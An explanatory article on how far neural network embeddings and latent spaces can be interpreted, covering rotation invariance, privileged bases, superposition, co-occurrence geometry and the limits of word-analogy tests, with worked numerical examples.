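# How far embeddings, latent spaces and transferred representations can be interpreted

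## What are embeddings, latent spaces and transfer learning?

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an input, such as a word, a photograph or a plot of land, and that people use in place of the input. Similar inputs tend to get similar numbers, so a computer can compare two documents, or a document and a picture, with simple arithmetic. A latent space is the space of all the lists that a network can produce at one stage of its computation. Transfer learning means reusing a network, or the lists it computes, for a task other than the original one. Engineers do all of this routinely, but interpreting the numbers is harder, and how far anyone can do it depends largely on what "interpret" means.

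### One sentence and one image

A neural network is a series of layers that do simple arithmetic. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the products and usually applies a small non-linear step, such as replacing negative results with zero. A neuron is the unit that computes one of the layer's output numbers, and its activation is that number for a particular input. The list, or vector, of all a layer's activations for one input is that layer's representation of the input. During training, a program measures how wrong the network's output is on some examples, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times, without anyone specifying what the numbers in the middle layers should represent.

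*EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google network that is small enough to follow from end to end. To embed the sentence "A dog is asleep on the sofa," the software first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A learned table gives each token a vector of 512 numbers, so if the sentence has eight tokens, eight vectors enter the network. They pass through 24 layers of a transformer, the design behind most current language models. In each layer, a step called attention moves information between positions, so the vector for "bank" can differ depending on whether it appears beside "river" or "loan". Another step transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the network averages the eight vectors into one, expands it from 512 to 768 numbers by a matrix multiplication, and rescales it to length 1 to produce the sentence's embedding.

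A photograph of the same dog first goes through a separate vision encoder, which cuts it into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, computes a vector for each, and pools neighbouring vectors until, by default, at most 280 remain. A learned linear map converts each of these to 512 numbers, the width that the main network accepts. The vectors then go through the same 24 layers, averaging and rescaling as the sentence, to produce 768 numbers in the same space.

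Every stage of the computation produces vectors, and all of them can be called representations. "Embedding" usually means a vector that someone keeps for use outside the layer that produced it, like the final 768 numbers. Each of those numbers gives the vector's position along one dimension, or axis, of the space. A direction is any line through the space, and it usually combines many dimensions.

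To compare two vectors, multiply them entry by entry and add up the products. This is the dot product, a·b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … . Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For vectors of length 1, such as those EmbeddingGemma 2 produces, it equals the dot product. For example, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) both have length 1, and their dot product is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. Replacing the second vector with (0.8, −0.6) gives 0.

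Training makes the embeddings of the sentence and the photograph similar. In the last main stage, Schechter Vera and colleagues used a contrastive loss, an error measure that compares a matching pair with mismatched ones. In simplified form, the loss for a query q and its match p is −log(P / (P + N)), where P is e raised to the power cos(q, p)/τ, N is the sum of the same expression over items that do not match, and τ is a small constant. With τ = 0.1, for example, the loss is about 0.007 if the match has cosine 0.8 and a single wrong item has 0.3. If the wrong item also reaches 0.8, the loss rises to 0.69. Training to reduce this loss pulls matches together and pushes other items away. The formula constrains the angles between whole vectors but gives no meaning to any individual number in them, which is one reason the axes of such a space can be arbitrary.

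### Encoders, decoders and reuse

An encoder is a network that turns inputs into representations. A decoder turns representations into outputs such as images, sounds or measurements. In an autoencoder, the encoder passes the input through a narrow layer, the decoder tries to rebuild the input from that layer's output, and training reduces the difference between the original and the reconstruction. The narrow layer cannot carry all the information in the input, so training leads it to keep what helps most with rebuilding. Its vectors make up the textbook latent space, called "latent" because nobody observes these quantities directly. In some designs, decoding a new point in that space can produce a plausible image that was never in the data.

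*AlphaEarth Foundations* (Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues, 2025) describes an encoder that Google DeepMind trained to map the Earth's land surface. The encoder uses 64 numbers to summarise satellite and other measurements of each ten-metre square of land over a period, normally a year. During training, decoders learned to reconstruct a sensor's measurements from those numbers, with a little noise added, along with a date and details of the sensor.

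Users receive the published 64 numbers and never retrain the network. The numbers serve as frozen features, meaning that the network's weights stay fixed while a small new model learns from the vectors. Brown and colleagues tried two kinds of small model: a nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a place the label of the labelled places with the most similar embeddings, and a single linear layer. Errors were about 24 per cent lower on average than with the next-best method across 15 mapping tasks, from oil palm plantations to evaporation, with at most 300 labelled points per class. *Assessing the Physical Interpretability of AlphaEarth Foundation Embeddings* (2026) used the same vectors, without rescaling, to predict a field's crop and irrigation method.

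Fine-tuning is the other common way to reuse a network. After a long first round of training on broad data, called pretraining, the network is trained further on the new task, which changes its weights. EmbeddingGemma 2 mixes the two approaches. Its main network and vision encoder came from Gemma 4, a pretrained family of Google models, and were fine-tuned, while its audio encoder stayed frozen. When Schechter Vera and colleagues also froze the vision encoder in a test on an intermediate version, the overall score on a benchmark of images, video and documents fell from 52.3 to 48.2. The pretrained vectors already contained much of the information the new task needed, though evidently not all of it.

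In *Fusion Embedding*, Tonmoy and Hoque (2026) froze an entire text, image and video model and an audio network, and trained only a connector of 16.4 million weights between them. They matched audio only with text. Searching for images by sound also worked, even though the training data contained no pairs of sounds and images, because text and images already shared a space.

### Where the ideas came from, and where they are now

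The oldest method still worth knowing is latent semantic analysis, from around 1990. It counts how often each word occurs in each document, then uses linear algebra to compress the table of counts into a short vector for each word. Neural versions are about as old. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, traces them to Geoffrey Hinton's work in 1986, which showed that a network can learn to spread a concept over many neurons. Autoencoders also go back to the 1980s.

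Word vectors became a standard tool in 2013 with word2vec, which Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*. To reduce computation, they removed the hidden layer used in earlier language models and, in one variant, trained the remaining network to predict the words around each word. Words that appear in similar contexts therefore get similar vectors. On analogy questions about meaning (Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to what?), this variant got 55 per cent right, compared with 23 per cent for an older kind of neural network trained on the same text. They also give the famous example in which the vector for king, minus man, plus woman, is close to the vector for queen, which they credit to slightly earlier work.

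Meanwhile, image researchers were reusing whole networks. In 2014, Zeiler and Fergus found that the early layers of a photo-labelling network responded to edges and the later ones to more complex patterns, as Barez and colleagues recount. Edges are useful for nearly any picture, so it made sense to start a new task from a network that already detected them.

In 2026 much everyday software relies on embeddings. A search engine can store a vector for every document and return the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. The text part of EmbeddingGemma 2 computes such vectors on a phone using 191 megabytes of memory. Recommendation systems similarly compare vectors for customers and products. Many image generators work in an autoencoder's latent space and decode the result into an image only at the end. Scientists use AlphaEarth vectors in place of raw satellite data when field measurements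 are scarce.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

A network's vectors may contain a pattern, such as a direction along which some inputs score high and others low. The pattern may track a feature, which is a property of the inputs that people may or may not have a word for. One can make at least four claims about such a pattern, and each needs its own evidence.

The pattern is distinct if it recurs reliably and a stated test separates it from other patterns. One such test is to retrain the network from a different random start and check whether the pattern reappears. This can be difficult because a network may store more features than it has dimensions, along directions that overlap slightly (superposition).

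A property is decodable if a simple second model, called a probe, can predict it from the representation. Researchers train the probe on some inputs, keeping the network's own weights fixed, and test it on others.

A pattern is human-meaningful if people can describe it in words and use that description to predict correctly when it will be active. The prediction is the hard part, because a label can fit the ten strongest examples and still fail on the next hundred. This is a current concern with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that break representations into many candidate features for people to name.

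A network uses a pattern if the pattern affects its output in normal operation. Establishing this requires removing or changing the pattern and checking whether the output changes, because observation alone is not enough. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) makes the same distinction between all the information an observer could decode from a representation and the part that later computation uses.

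A counting experiment shows that a pattern can have one property and lack another. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, fine-tuned a pretrained image network to count black shapes, from one to ten, until it made no mistakes. The network keeps one vector for each patch of the image and an extra vector from which it takes its answer. At every layer, they trained a probe to predict the count from the vector of a single patch containing a shape. They also ran the network on two images with different counts, copied a patch's vector from one run into the other, and checked whether the answer changed.

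In the final layers the probe got the count right more than 90 per cent of the time, but copying the vector changed nothing. The network was not using the count there, even though it was decodable and easy to put into words. In the middle layers the probe did poorly, yet copying a patch's vector could flip the answer from one to two. Part of the final-layer result follows from the design, because information still in the patches after the last attention step cannot reach the answer. The evidence comes from one trained network and 20 pairs of artificial images. It is enough to prove that a network can ignore information a probe decodes well and use information a probe decodes poorly, but it tells us little about how often either happens.

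Something similar happens in language models. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the last layer recovered the right answer in 74 per cent of the trials in which the model had given a wrong one. Guessing would have been right about 2 per cent of the time.

A representation is partially interpretable if it has some but not all of the four properties. The AlphaEarth vectors are a fair example. According to *Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning* (2026), earlier work by Rahman tied single dimensions to particular environmental properties and reconstructed most environmental variables from all 64 dimensions. Much of the embedding is therefore decodable, and some of it may be human-meaningful. These findings don't show whether AlphaEarth's own decoders rely on those patterns.

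### Does "interpretable" require words?

Researchers disagree about whether interpretability requires descriptions that people can understand. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets* (2025) reports a common definition from Gilpin and colleagues, in which an interpretable system produces descriptions simple enough for a person to understand, in a vocabulary that person knows. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) is stricter. It assumes a user with a fixed formal vocabulary, and the concepts that match this vocabulary should fully determine the model's output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) treats interpretability as an interface through which a person can inspect a model and act on it. Part of that interface consists of similar training examples without descriptions.

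Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, still want explanations in words but doubt that existing words are enough. They propose coining new ones for concepts that machines have and people lack. They consider the objection that a longer description in ordinary language is always available, and reply that long descriptions are too clumsy to build further ideas on.

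Barez and colleagues allow a concept to be any distinct, reusable unit of information, with or without a natural human description. They reserve "feature" for whatever in the network corresponds to a human-interpretable concept, which leaves no term for whatever corresponds to the other concepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat it as a conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms inside networks that generalise well. If that is false, they argue, explaining networks by their internal mechanisms is hopeless.

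## Why do the single numbers in an embedding usually mean nothing?

The numbers in a vector depend on the choice of axes, and for many embeddings the training objective doesn't favour one set of axes over another. Four made-up word vectors show this. In the original version below, the first number stands for royalty and the second for gender.

| Word | Original | After a 45-degree rotation |
|---|---|---|
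| king | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |
| queen | (1, −1) | (0, −1.41) |
| man | (−1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| woman | (−1, −1) | (−1.41, 0) |

The rotation turns every (x, y) into ((x + y)/√2, (y − x)/√2) and leaves every dot product unchanged. The dot product of king and queen is still 0, and that of king and woman is still −2. King − man + woman also still equals queen, which is (1, −1) in the original numbers and (0, −1.41) in the rotated ones. But the first number no longer measures royalty. It is now 1.41 for king, −1.41 for woman and 0 for queen and man, a pattern that no ordinary word describes.

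The same holds in any number of dimensions. A rotation or reflection is a matrix Q for which QᵀQ is the identity matrix, the matrix that changes nothing. The dot product of two rotated vectors is therefore

(Qa)·(Qb) = aᵀQᵀQb = a·b

A loss computed only from dot products or cosines, such as the contrastive loss described earlier, has the same value after the rotation. If the network's last step is a matrix multiplication, multiplying that matrix by Q gives a second network that produces the rotated vectors and has the same loss. Papageorgiou (2026), in *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints*, proves the equivalent result for embeddings used in a linear prediction. Rotating both the embedding and the weights applied to it leaves every prediction unchanged, so Papageorgiou advises interpreting relationships between embeddings instead of their coordinate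 values.

Because of this freedom, two training runs of the same method on the same texts end in different orientations, since training starts from random weights (*Word Embeddings*, 2020). Directly comparing a word's vectors from the two runs is therefore meaningless, even if every relationship between words is the same in both.

### What a change of axes preserves

Some embeddings have even more freedom. Latent semantic analysis, word2vec and GloVe (a similar method from 2014) learn one set of vectors for words and another for the contexts in which words appear. Carrington, Bharath and Preston point out in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (2019) that all three objectives depend only on the products between the two sets. One can therefore multiply the word vectors by any invertible matrix and cancel the effect with a matching change to the context vectors.

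For example, if we triple the first number of every word vector above and divide the first number of every context vector by three, the predictions stay the same and king − man + woman is still queen. But king is now (3, 1) and queen is (3, −1), so their cosine similarity has gone from 0 to 0.8. Carrington and colleagues calculate that in d dimensions there are d(d + 1)/2 − 1 independent ways to change the cosines like this without changing the objective, which is 45,149 ways for 300 dimensions. If one word embedding beats another on a word-similarity test, part of the difference may therefore come from an arbitrary choice among equally good solutions.

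Carrington and colleagues show that requiring the word vectors' coordinates to be uncorrelated and equal in overall size narrows the choice of coordinates to rotations and reflections. *Revisiting Skip-Gram Negative Sampling Model with Rectification* (2018) treats these as the only harmless ambiguity. *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) instead compares two embeddings by the word co-occurrence probabilities they predict, which stay the same under any invertible change of coordinates.

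Yao, Li and Liu (2026) turn this into a general rule in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. They ask which changes of coordinates a claim about a representation stays true under, and sort those changes into three nested families. In the table, h is a vector, A is an invertible matrix, Q is a rotation or reflection, s is a positive number and t is a fixed shift.

| Family | Change | What survives |
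|---|---|---|
| Affine maps | h becomes Ah + t | Straight lines, the dimension of a subspace, equal offsets such as king − man = queen − woman |
| Similarities | h becomes sQh + t | All of the above, plus angles between directions and the ranking of nearest neighbours |
| Isometries | h becomes Qh + t | All of the above, plus lengths of offsets and distances between points |

The table leaves out the value of a single coordinate because every family includes rotations, which can change that value. Any similarity transformation preserves the cosine between two differences, such as king − man and queen − woman, but a shift t can change the cosine between the raw vectors for king and queen.

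Yao and colleagues argue that we can't protect a claim by allowing only the changes that leave it true, because the design of the network already allows certain changes. Suppose two settings of the weights give the same output for every possible input, but a statement about the internal vectors is true for only one of them. That statement can't be about the function the model computes, because it depends on which of the two equivalent settings someone happened to pick.

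In attention, for example, each head (one of several units that work in parallel within a layer) computes a query vector and a key vector at every position. In the standard design, only the dot products between queries and keys affect what follows. A matrix applied to the keys can cancel any invertible matrix applied to the queries, so the angles between keys are arbitrary, even though angles elsewhere in the same network may not be. Yao and colleagues apply this point to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding some keys based on their cosine similarity. Two models that behave identically without KeyDiff could discard different keys once it is switched on. Yao and colleagues dispute that these cosines can explain the model's computation, not that KeyDiff works.

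One objection is that training produces one particular set of weights, and their geometry is a fact about the model people have. Yao and colleagues accept this and ask only that anyone generalising beyond that model first show that the geometry recurs across training runs.

### What can fix the axes

The axes do matter when a function acts on each number separately. Many layers apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. It turns the original vector for queen, (1, −1), into (1, 0), but turns the rotated one, (0, −1.41), into (0, 0). No later matrix can recover (1, 0) from (0, 0), so the vectors can't be rotated freely at that point in the network. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call such axes a privileged basis and use the word "neuron" only for them.

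A privileged axis could have a meaning of its own, but it need not. The evidence on neurons in trained networks is mixed. Elhage and colleagues found clean, single-purpose neurons in some image networks and thought them rare in large language models. More recently, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons in the part of a transformer layer that processes each vector separately form as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do. Sparsity is a property of the computation, though, and tests with human judges are needed to show whether people can name neurons more easily than other directions.

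The optimizer, the rule that converts measured errors into weight changes, can also single out axes. Plain gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to the gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes with each weight. If the coordinates are rotated, the step rotates with them. Adam, a very common optimizer, divides each coordinate's step by a running estimate of the size of that coordinate's gradient, so its step depends on the choice of axes. On the first step, this division leaves little more than the signs, so a gradient of (3, 1) gives a step along (1, 1). In coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient is (2.83, −1.41) and the step is along (1, −1), which is (1.41, 0) in the original coordinates.

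In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) studied a language model with 200 million parameters and found that, in a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 dimensions of the residual stream sometimes took extreme values. The residual stream is the running vector to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. The finding was unexpected because layers read and write this vector through full matrices, which should make its axes arbitrary. They measured the extreme values with kurtosis, which describes how heavy the tails of a distribution are and equals 3 for a bell curve. A vector in a random orientation should score about 3, and the model's vectors scored far higher.

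They then removed the small dependence on axes in the network's normalisation step, but the extreme values remained. When they rotated the trained model at random, its performance barely changed, so the model did not need those axes to work. That left Adam as the most likely cause. Caples and Neuhaus tested this in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* by training the same 12-million-parameter model twice. With Adam, kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the bell-curve value. With a form of gradient descent, it stayed at about that value, although training took roughly 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

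The choice of optimizer can also change what a network learns. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) trained copies of a transformer that initially computed the same function and differed only by rotations inside the attention heads. Gradient descent kept the copies equivalent, but Adam made them diverge at the first step, and by the end the matrices that determine their attention scores differed by 56 per cent. Muon, a newer optimizer, is unaffected by these rotations, so how special the axes are may depend on how a model was trained. According to *Do Words Matter?* (2026), penalising large weights does not favour any particular axes, but drawing each starting weight from a uniform distribution slightly does.

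Independent component analysis (ICA) is a statistical method that can choose axes after training. It assumes that the data are mixtures of hidden quantities that vary independently, and tries to recover those quantities. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka (2023), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis for principled disentanglement in unsupervised deep learning*, explain when this is possible. If the hidden quantities follow bell curves with equal spread, the cloud of data is perfectly round and looks the same after any rotation, so the original axes cannot be recovered. If at most one of them follows a bell curve and the mixing is linear, the data determine them all, apart from their order, sign and scale. If the mixing is non-linear and unrestricted, independence is not enough to recover them.

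In practice, ICA first shifts and rescales the data so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. *A Tutorial on Independent Component Analysis* (2014) shows that this step, called whitening, leaves only a rotation to find. ICA then looks for the rotation that makes the distributions of the coordinates least like bell curves, because a sum of independent quantities is usually closer to a bell curve than the quantities themselves are.

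Suppose the four words are equally likely. Their original coordinates are then independent, since knowing whether a word is royal doesn't help predict its gender. The rotated coordinates are uncorrelated but dependent, because whenever one is non-zero the other must be zero. Each original coordinate has a kurtosis of 1, while each rotated coordinate has a kurtosis of 2, which is closer to the bell curve's 3. ICA therefore picks the original axes and recovers royalty and gender without using labels for either.

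Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, applied independent component analysis to 300-dimensional word vectors. Many of the new axes had a recognisable theme. For example, "Ferrari" scored high on one axis whose top words were about cars and on another whose top words were about Italian things. Axes from embeddings trained separately on seven languages also matched well, and much better than those from principal component analysis, which orders directions by how much the data vary along them. However, the axes were labelled using only their top-scoring words.

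Sparsity can fix axes too. A typical sparsity penalty adds up the absolute values of the coordinates, which favours vectors with many zeros. Yao and colleagues note that such a penalty leaves only the order and signs of the coordinates free. But the axes it selects may not be the ones people would choose. Each original word vector has a penalty of 2, and each rotated one has a penalty of 1.41. The penalty therefore selects the rotated axes, on which every word has one non-zero number, but these axes have no convenient names. For the same four points, ICA selects the royalty and gender axes.

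### More features than dimensions

Under superposition, no rotation can give every feature its own axis, because there are more features than axes.

A space with d dimensions can hold only d directions at exact right angles to each other, but it can hold far more that are nearly at right angles. If two directions are chosen at random by setting each coordinate to plus or minus 1/√d, their dot product is usually close to zero. A standard probability bound guarantees that 768 dimensions can hold at least 2,100 directions whose pairwise dot products are all within 0.2 of zero, and that 1,536 dimensions can hold more than 4.6 million.

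To store features this way, a network gives each feature a direction. It then multiplies each active feature's direction by the feature's strength and adds up the results. Taking the dot product with a feature's direction recovers that feature's strength, plus some interference from every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. The interference stays small when only a few features are active, but it can add up to a large error when hundreds are.

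Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with very small networks. Each network compressed a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions, then tried to rebuild the list, with a ReLU at the end. When all the features were usually active, the network kept only as many features as it had dimensions. When each feature was rarely active, it kept more, with some interference between them. Without the ReLU, it never kept more features than dimensions. When a network had two dimensions and five equally important features, each active 5 per cent of the time, the features' directions formed a regular pentagon.

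The pentagon's arithmetic can be checked by hand, with the features labelled A to E in order around it. Neighbouring directions have a dot product of 0.31, and the others have −0.81. If only A is active, with strength 1, the readings are 1 for A, 0.31 for B and E, and −0.81 for C and D. Subtracting 0.31 and replacing negative results with zero leaves only A, and slightly longer vectors make up for the lost strength. If A and C are active together, their readings are only 0.19 each, while B, which is absent, has a reading of 0.62, so the network gets this case badly wrong. But if the features are independent and each is active 5 per cent of the time, two or more are active on only about 2 per cent of inputs, so storing all five is still worthwhile.

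This also explains why a neuron may be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to unrelated things. Suppose the first axis points along A. Feature A then raises the first number by 1, but B and E each raise it by 0.31, and C and D lower it by 0.81. The first number therefore rises for three features that may have nothing in common. Rotating the pentagon only changes the mixture, because two axes can't be matched one to one with five features. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

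In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) study how many features a layer can hold when they are stored as directions and read by a dot product. They prove that if there are m features and at most k are active at once, a number of neurons proportional to k² log m is enough to read every feature to within a fixed error.

Because features interfere with each other, the number of neurons needed depends much more on how many features are active at once than on how many there are in total. If no two feature directions overlap by more than ε/k, then k active features together cause an error of at most about ε. Random directions for m features achieve such small overlaps with around 4k² ln(m)/ε² dimensions. For a million features with five active at once and errors below 0.5, that is about 5,500 neurons. Allowing ten active features raises this to about 22,000,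 whereas going from a million features to a trillion, with five still active, raises it only to about 11,000.

Garg and colleagues also prove that no other arrangement can do much better. With too few neurons, some feature must overlap noticeably with at least 2k others. At least k of those overlaps have the same sign, so their errors add up. Adding a threshold and a simple activation function such as ReLU to each reading does not change how fast the required number of neurons grows. A more elaborate non-linear method could work with a number of neurons proportional to only k log(m/k), so a layer may contain features that no linear probe can read accurately.

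The result also complicates the idea that a feature has one direction, because a network can store a feature along one vector and read it with another. Suppose it stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. Reading "cat" with (1, −1) and "happy" with (0, 1) separates them perfectly. The vector that reads one feature needs to be nearly at right angles to the vectors that store the others, but the storage vectors can be close to parallel unless the lengths of both kinds of vector are tightly limited. These proofs only show what is possible, so training may not find such arrangements, and later layers may not use all the features they could read.

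An embedding can therefore encode a property exactly even when none of its individual numbers has a meaning. In the rotated example, subtracting the second number from the first and dividing by 1.41 gives royalty exactly: 1 for king and queen, −1 for man and woman. The first number alone has a correlation of 0.71 with royalty, which could suggest that it represents royalty, but it has the same correlation with gender. Correlations between single dimensions and environmental properties, like those Rahman reported for AlphaEarth, need the same caution, because a dimension can correlate with a property without representing it.

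## What do distances and directions between embeddings tell us?

Rotating an embedding changes its individual numbers but preserves every distance and angle, so the distances and angles are where to look for meaning. For word vectors, much of this geometry is a compressed record of how often words appear near each other in the training text, and researchers can calculate some of the resulting shapes from those counts alone.

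### From word counts to geometry

Let P(i) be the share of a text made up of word i, and P(i, j) the probability of finding words i and j within a few words of each other. If words were scattered at random, P(i, j) would equal P(i)P(j). Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, measure the departure from chance with

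M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / ½(P(i, j) + P(i)P(j))

M is 0 for a pair that co-occurs exactly as often as chance predicts, 1 for a pair that co-occurs three times as often, −1 for a third as often, and −2 for a pair that never co-occurs. M is close to an older measure, pointwise mutual information (PMI), which is the logarithm of P(i, j)/(P(i)P(j)) and equals 1.10 for the pair that co-occurs three times as often as chance predicts. The two measures differ most for pairs that never co-occur, where PMI is minus infinity.

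Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that word2vec would reproduce a table of pointwise mutual information (PMI) values if its vectors had enough dimensions. In practice, the vectors have a few hundred dimensions for a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words, so they can only approximate the table, and it was unclear which approximation training finds.

Karkada and colleagues answer this for a simplified word2vec. They replace the loss with a polynomial that matches it closely when the vectors are small, use the same vectors for words and contexts, and weight all word pairs equally. The loss then becomes, apart from constants, the sum over all pairs of

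(wᵢ·wⱼ − M(i, j))²

Training therefore pushes the dot product of every two word vectors towards the corresponding entry in the table. The best solution uses the table's eigenvectors. An eigenvector of M is a list with one number per word that multiplication by M only rescales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. Each eigenvector is a pattern of association across the whole vocabulary, and a larger eigenvalue means that the pattern accounts for more of the table. With d dimensions, word i gets the vector

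wᵢ = (√λ₁ v₁(i), √λ₂ v₂(i), …, √λ_d v_d(i))

where v₁ to v_d are the eigenvectors with the d largest eigenvalues, λ₁ to λ_d. Any rotation of these vectors is an equally good solution.

If the vectors start out very small, training picks up the patterns one at a time, strongest first. Learning pattern k takes roughly (1/λₖ) ln(λₖ/s²), where λₖ is the pattern's eigenvalue and s is its initial size, so a pattern with twice the eigenvalue takes a little over half as long. On two billion words of Wikipedia, each of the strongest patterns corresponded to a recognisable topic.

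The theorem doesn't cover word2vec itself, and nobody has a formula for the solution when the word pairs have general weights. Karkada and colleagues did find that the real algorithm went through similar stages, learned similar patterns and scored similarly on benchmarks. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives a related account for models that predict the next word, in which concepts again emerge as the main patterns in the statistics of the training text.

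### Why king − man + woman gives queen

The loss has no term for analogies. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) explain why they emerge in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* by treating each word as a set of binary attributes, such as royal or not, feminine or masculine, plural or singular. They assume that each attribute independently affects which other words a word appears with. In the simplest case, the chance that two words appear together is multiplied by 1 + sₖ if they share attribute k and by 1 − sₖ if they differ on it. The effects of several attributes multiply.

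Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If αᵢₖ is +1 or −1 depending on whether word i has attribute k, then

PMI(i, j) = constant + Σₖ γₖ αᵢₖ αⱼₖ, with γₖ = ½ ln((1 + sₖ)/(1 − sₖ))

The patterns in this table, apart from a constant one, are the attributes themselves. Suppose that s is 0.6 for royalty and 1/3 for gender, which makes γ 0.69 and 0.35. Leaving out a constant that all words share, each word's vector consists of its royalty times √0.69 and its gender times √0.35:

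| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| king | (0.83, 0.59) |
| queen | (0.83, −0.59) |
| man | (−0.83, 0.59) |
| woman | (−0.83, −0.59) |

The four words form a rectangle, so the step from man to king equals the step from woman to queen. In this model the analogy is exact however strong the attributes are, as long as the embedding has enough dimensions to represent them all.

The logarithm matters because a table of the raw ratios P(i, j)/(P(i)P(j)) has further patterns for combinations of attributes, which distort the rectangles as an embedding gains dimensions. Korchinski and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia text, using 19,544 analogy questions from Mikolov and colleagues. Embeddings built from the logarithm were more accurate than those built from the raw ratios, and their accuracy levelled off as dimensions were added.

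Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020), in *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, removed the co-occurrences of pairs such as "king" and "queen" from the training text and found that they were not the main source of the regularity behind the analogy. The attribute model explains this result, because the gender of "king" shows in how often it appears near thousands of other words, and removing its co-occurrences with "queen" leaves those other co-occurrences in place.

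With d attributes there are 2^d possible words, and the eigenvalues that correspond to the attributes grow in proportion to 2^d. Deleting every masculine–feminine pair disturbs the table by at most about √(2^d). For 20 attributes, the disturbance is at most about a thousand, while the eigenvalues are about a million. When Korchinski and colleagues blanked out the relevant pairs in the Wikipedia table, accuracy fell only slightly. It eventually broke down in embeddings with very many dimensions, because these also reproduce the gaps left by the deletion.

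The earlier paper *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) proves that if the vectors reproduce the word–context table exactly, an analogy holds only when all its word pairs have the same value of a modified PMI, which depends on how often the two words in a pair occur together. Real embeddings, however, compress the table, and the deletion experiments suggest that compression lets them fill in a missing pair from the rest of the table.

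The attribute model still oversimplifies language. It assigns every word a single sense, although words like "bank" have several, and it leaves out attributes that form hierarchies.

### What do analogy tests measure?

To answer "man is to king as woman is to what?", a program computes king − man + woman and returns the word with the nearest vector. The usual scoring rule excludes the three words in the question, which can hide a failure where one of them has the nearest vector.

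In another made-up example, king is at (10, 0), queen at (10, 1), man at (0, 0) and woman at (0, 0.2), with no other words nearby. King − man + woman is (10, 0.2), which is closest to king, so the answer is queen only because the rule excludes king. If woman is instead at (0, −0.2), the step from man to woman points the opposite way from the step from king to queen, but the answer is still queen. That answer is scored as correct because queen is the nearest neighbour of king, and the supposed gender direction contributes nothing.

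Results on real embeddings give some reason to be cautious about analogy scores. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe vectors got 75 per cent on one analogy test but less than 30 per cent on BATS, a larger one. Rogers and colleagues found in 2017 that scores depend on how closely related the words in a question already are, according to *Can language models learn analogical reasoning?* (2023). If so, a high score partly reflects how close those words already are in the embedding space. Neither result shows how much of the 75 per cent came from the exclusion rule.

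Defenders of the analogies can partly answer these objections. Korchinski and colleagues score analogies by searching the whole vocabulary, including the words in the question, so their comparison of logarithms with raw ratios doesn't depend on the exclusion rule. The deletion experiments are also evidence against the idea that analogies merely reflect how often the paired words occur together. But two words can be near neighbours without ever occurring together, so deleting their co-occurrences doesn't rule out the neighbour effect.

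A better test of a direction is whether it puts words in the same order as people do, which avoids using nearest neighbours. Erk and Apidianaki (2024) ran this test in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*. To get a direction for danger, for example, they averaged the differences between the embeddings of opposites such as "safe" and "dangerous". They then projected the embeddings of animal names onto it and compared the resulting order with people's ratings. They did the same for properties such as size, wealth and speed in other categories.

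With GloVe vectors, these directions put 64 per cent of word pairs in the right order, compared with 49 per cent for guessing and 58 per cent for ranking words by how common they are. Social scientists use this method to study stereotypes, so a 6-point margin over word frequency is small. Fitting a direction to the human ratings alone did worse, at 54 per cent, probably because about 40 rated words are too few to determine a direction in 300 dimensions. Combining the ratings with the opposites raised the figure to 80 per cent. So the space often contains a direction that orders words roughly as people would, but subtracting a few opposites is an unreliable way to find it.

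Some relations may have no usable direction. Lee and colleagues describe a study of the language models GPT-J and OLMo by Merullo and colleagues, who found that a linear map could take a country to its capital but not a company to its chief executive. Such maps tended to exist only for relations whose words often occur together in the training data. This roughly fits the idea that the geometry comes from co-occurrence, though the evidence is a correlation.

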